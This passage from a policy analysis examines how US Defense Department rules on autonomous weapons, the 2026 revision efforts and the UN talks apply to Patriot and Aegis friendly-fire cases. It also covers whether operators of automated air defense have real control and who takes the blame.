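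These conditions are fairly loose. Military usage counts aircraft as materiel, so the wording does not rule out firing at a crewed jet. "Local" defense can include a weapon that is not at the base it protects, if a network connects them. An attack qualifies if it is either time-critical or saturating, so a single ballistic missile is enough. Patriot's missile defense would therefore have qualified in 2003, even though Iraq fired few missiles.

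Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and its wording doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack. The case for automatic fire is much weaker for these weapons, because a late shot would mean losing a machine rather than a crew.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They still need ordinary approval and must meet the directive's other requirements, but none of this requires a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The directive instead requires that a weapon let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

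That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. This is reasonable up to a point, since a C-RAM battle captain has far less time than an Aegis captain watching an airliner. But the standard doesn't set a minimum time for the decision or specify what an operator must be able to see.

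The definition of a supervised weapon is a little more demanding. The weapon must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot seems to meet this requirement because it has an abort function. When a battery fired on White's F/A-18, however, the tactical director may have had less than ten seconds to use it, with nothing on the screen that clearly showed a mistake. Whether Patriot qualifies could therefore depend on whether an official accepts the abort function alone as enough or also requires a realistic chance to use it.

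### Whether the directive would have helped in 2003

The directive has more to offer in its rules on training, interfaces and testing, several of which address things that went wrong with Patriot:

| Requirement in the 2023 directive | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|
| The interface makes clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | An order to ready the launchers also caused one to fire |
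| Operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions | The Army had not taught crews that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile |
| The services watch for changes in the environment that call for new tests | The coalition operated about 60 Patriot units, closer together than the Army had planned |
| Commanders use the system in line with its design, testing and training | Commanders improvised the standby arrangement after the Tornado's loss |

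The interface rule comes closest to addressing a direct cause. The Department of Defense also requires clear feedback on a system's status. If the command post display had warned that any launcher brought to ready would fire, the tactical director might have given a different order. But the order went to the batteries by voice, and rules about displays do not cover how orders are worded.

Testing might have exposed the same problem. A crew could have put a simulated missile on the screen, brought a simulated launcher to ready and watched what happened. The directive, though, mainly covers changes to hardware and software. It provides for extra tests of each "new or revised operating state", as the Pentagon's test office directs, but it's unclear whether a new habit of leaving launchers on standby would count as one.

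The training rule has been the hardest to put into practice. The services must certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment and must review the training periodically. In late 2017, five years after the first version of the directive took effect, DOT&E found that Patriot training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The service that trains the crews also certifies them, and the directive sets no passing standard.

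It sets no acceptable error rate either. The Department of Defense explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this need not be the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Patriot's errors in 2003 amounted to one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, which might sound acceptable, or 18 percent of engagements, which would not. An official would have to choose between these measures to decide whether the error rate was acceptable.

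### Revising the directive in 2026

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the rules described above may soon change.

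A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) worried that the Pentagon would shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, a danger that was not a factor in the 2003 cases. If the victims were an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might restrict American use of its bases.

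The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put parts of the directive into law. Its draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control. The draft would also require them to record the data and logic behind target selection, records that investigators lacked after White's death.

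The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. This could be more useful than another definition of human judgment because it might reveal mistaken engagements that crews stopped. But the committee would have DOT&E judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

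The Pentagon must already report any waiver of the directive to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. These reports would probably not cover a supervised air defense weapon that qualifies for the exemption, because it needs no waiver of the senior review.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pressing for faster approvals in counter-drone defense, a closely related field. A September memo from Hegseth requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Under the corrected version of November 5, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memos cover approvals for equipment and its use, not an operator's decision to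 fire. Neither report mentions a matching record of accidents that a delay prevented, so the paperwork may make caution appear to have only drawbacks.

### Nominal control or control in advance

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, drew a much less favorable lesson from air defense in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that decades of automation have left operators supervising decisions they can neither follow nor properly question. In their view, human control is only nominal unless operators understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, know what is happening in the surrounding airspace, and are able to challenge the system's choice.

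The Tornado shootdown is strong evidence for this. The Patriot crew probably approved the launch by hand, but because they lacked most of that knowledge, their approval gave them very little control over whether the launch was justified.

Bode and Watts also argue more broadly that states learn what is acceptable from what militaries repeatedly do, often without open debate. If militaries treat a barely informed operator as sufficient for air defense, governments may accept the same arrangement in other weapons. The Pentagon's exemption for weapons that defend drones is at least consistent with this, since it permits supervised weapons without the emergency that had justified them.

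Hawley reached a similar conclusion from inside the Army. He wrote in 2017 that air defense systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but that nobody had clearly defined it. Developers and users confidently claimed to meet the requirement, even if that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. An automated system with an inadequately trained crew is therefore, in his view, in effect fully automatic, because the crew can stop the weapon in theory but doesn't know when to.

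He was also no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be, and thought it might be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, certifying operators protects much less than the directive assumes. Alpha Battery's refusal to fire on the second F/A-18 is a reason to be less pessimistic, since its officers were trained in the same system.

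People who accept air defense as a precedent can object that Bode and Watts concentrate on disasters. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against real missiles, and approving a correct recommendation does not show that a crew's control is nominal. On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude and crew members reported the wrong one, so more human involvement would hardly have helped. These points are fair, but the correct engagements also prove little about the operators, because they would have ended the same way with nobody at the console.

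A better argument for the precedent is that defenses can fail without automatic fire. In 1987, USS Stark's crew left its Phalanx in standby and two missiles hit the ship. Against large salvos, operators may not have time to approve each shot. If 40 rockets arrived within a minute and an operator needed five seconds to check each one, the checks would take 200 seconds. Five operators dividing the work would still need 40 seconds, longer than the flight of the rockets and mortar rounds in the C-RAM example. Bode and Watts can reply that this explains why militaries use automatic fire but doesn't show that the person watching it is in control.

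Defenders of supervised weapons answer that limits on place, time and target are a form of human control, because a person chooses them before the attack. The Department of Defense takes this approach when it requires a weapon to keep its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for more input. Aegis doctrine statements are the best example. A captain has weeks to write them and can test them against ordinary traffic, which is a much better way to decide what kinds of object to shoot at than a few seconds at a console.

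Advance limits are weak because the machine determines whether an object falls within them. Anti-radiation missiles were a narrow and sensible target category in 2003, but the Tornado fell into it when the computer misidentified the aircraft as a missile. Time limits also did little, because the batteries stayed on guard for weeks. And the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the prospect of a saturation attack can justify a system that also fires automatically when no such attack is under way.

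Bode and Watts therefore seem right about Patriot in 2003, while their opponents have the better case on rockets and mortar rounds. The difference depends more on what else is in the airspace than on the operators. So evidence that C-RAM is safe does little to show that Patriot is, even though the Pentagon's exemption covers both.

### Air defense in the UN talks

The same disagreement recurs in the UN talks, where a group of government experts has been discussing possible rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has long cited air defense as a use of autonomous weapons that militaries already tightly limit. The weapons fire at objects, usually in places with few civilians, while a person watches and can switch them off. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations, which it has continued to promote, would require similar limits for any autonomous weapon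 that remains legal, including human supervision with "timely" intervention and deactivation.

The word "timely" is a small but useful addition because it rules out a stop button that nobody could press in time. It doesn't ensure that the person would know there was something to stop.

The United States wants more flexible wording. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American representatives opposed fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, and repeated the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Allies express much the same idea in different words. A comparison on The Cove lists "context-appropriate human involvement" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's. None of these phrases is specific enough to settle whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had enough control.

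The draft text the experts considered in 2025 combined the two approaches. It called for human judgment and control suited to the context, and treated limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to provide them. By July 2026 the talks had still not produced a treaty, partly because states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is, according to Just Security. A state that wants to keep its air defenses has reason to favor a definition that excludes them, or rules they already meet.

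Friendly fire is also an awkward subject for these talks, because the laws of war protect civilians and people who are out of the fight, but not soldiers from their own side's mistakes. A weapon could satisfy the ICRC's limits by operating far from civilians and still shoot down a friendly jet. But a similar failure can also bring down a civilian aircraft, as it did with Iran Air 655.

### Who takes the blame

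American policy puts great weight on human responsibility. As the Lieber Institute describes it, the commander or operator remains accountable for the outcome, whatever help a computer gave. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the 2026 White House memorandum likewise places accountability for military AI within the chain of command.

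*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. A policy that holds operators accountable without guaranteeing them enough time and information creates the conditions for this.

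Of the people in these cases, the tactical director fits Elish's theory most closely. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort missiles that the director had not meant to launch, although Central Command later announced that no discipline was warranted. The Japanese inquiry into the A-6 shootdown also blamed both the officer who gave the order to fire and his captain. But that officer could choose when to give the order, so he had more control than the theory assumes.

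Other cases fit the theory poorly. The Army did not punish the crew that shot down the Tornado, and Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. That explanation drew attention away from Patriot's faults, as the theory predicts, but it placed the blame on the transponder rather than the lieutenant. After the Vincennes shootdown, the secretary of defense had the only letter of censure withdrawn.

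The captain of the Gettysburg, who left his command the month after the shootdown, had far more authority than a Patriot lieutenant, so it was fair for investigators to examine his decision closely. But the Navy's public summary left out the faulty IFF equipment, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought that only the people had failed, not the ship's systems.

Overall, the military treated operators more leniently than the theory suggests. Clearing a crew because it followed procedure is fair to the crew, but it doesn't establish who was responsible for the procedure. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the duty of care applies to people who authorize or direct the use of a weapon as well as to those who operate it, so investigators can look beyond the crew. The services must also certify their operators' training, so after a mistaken shot investigators could ask who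 certified the crew and on what evidence. The Army's board found in 2003 that Patriot crews had trained to a limited standard, and the public accounts don't mention anyone being held accountable for that.
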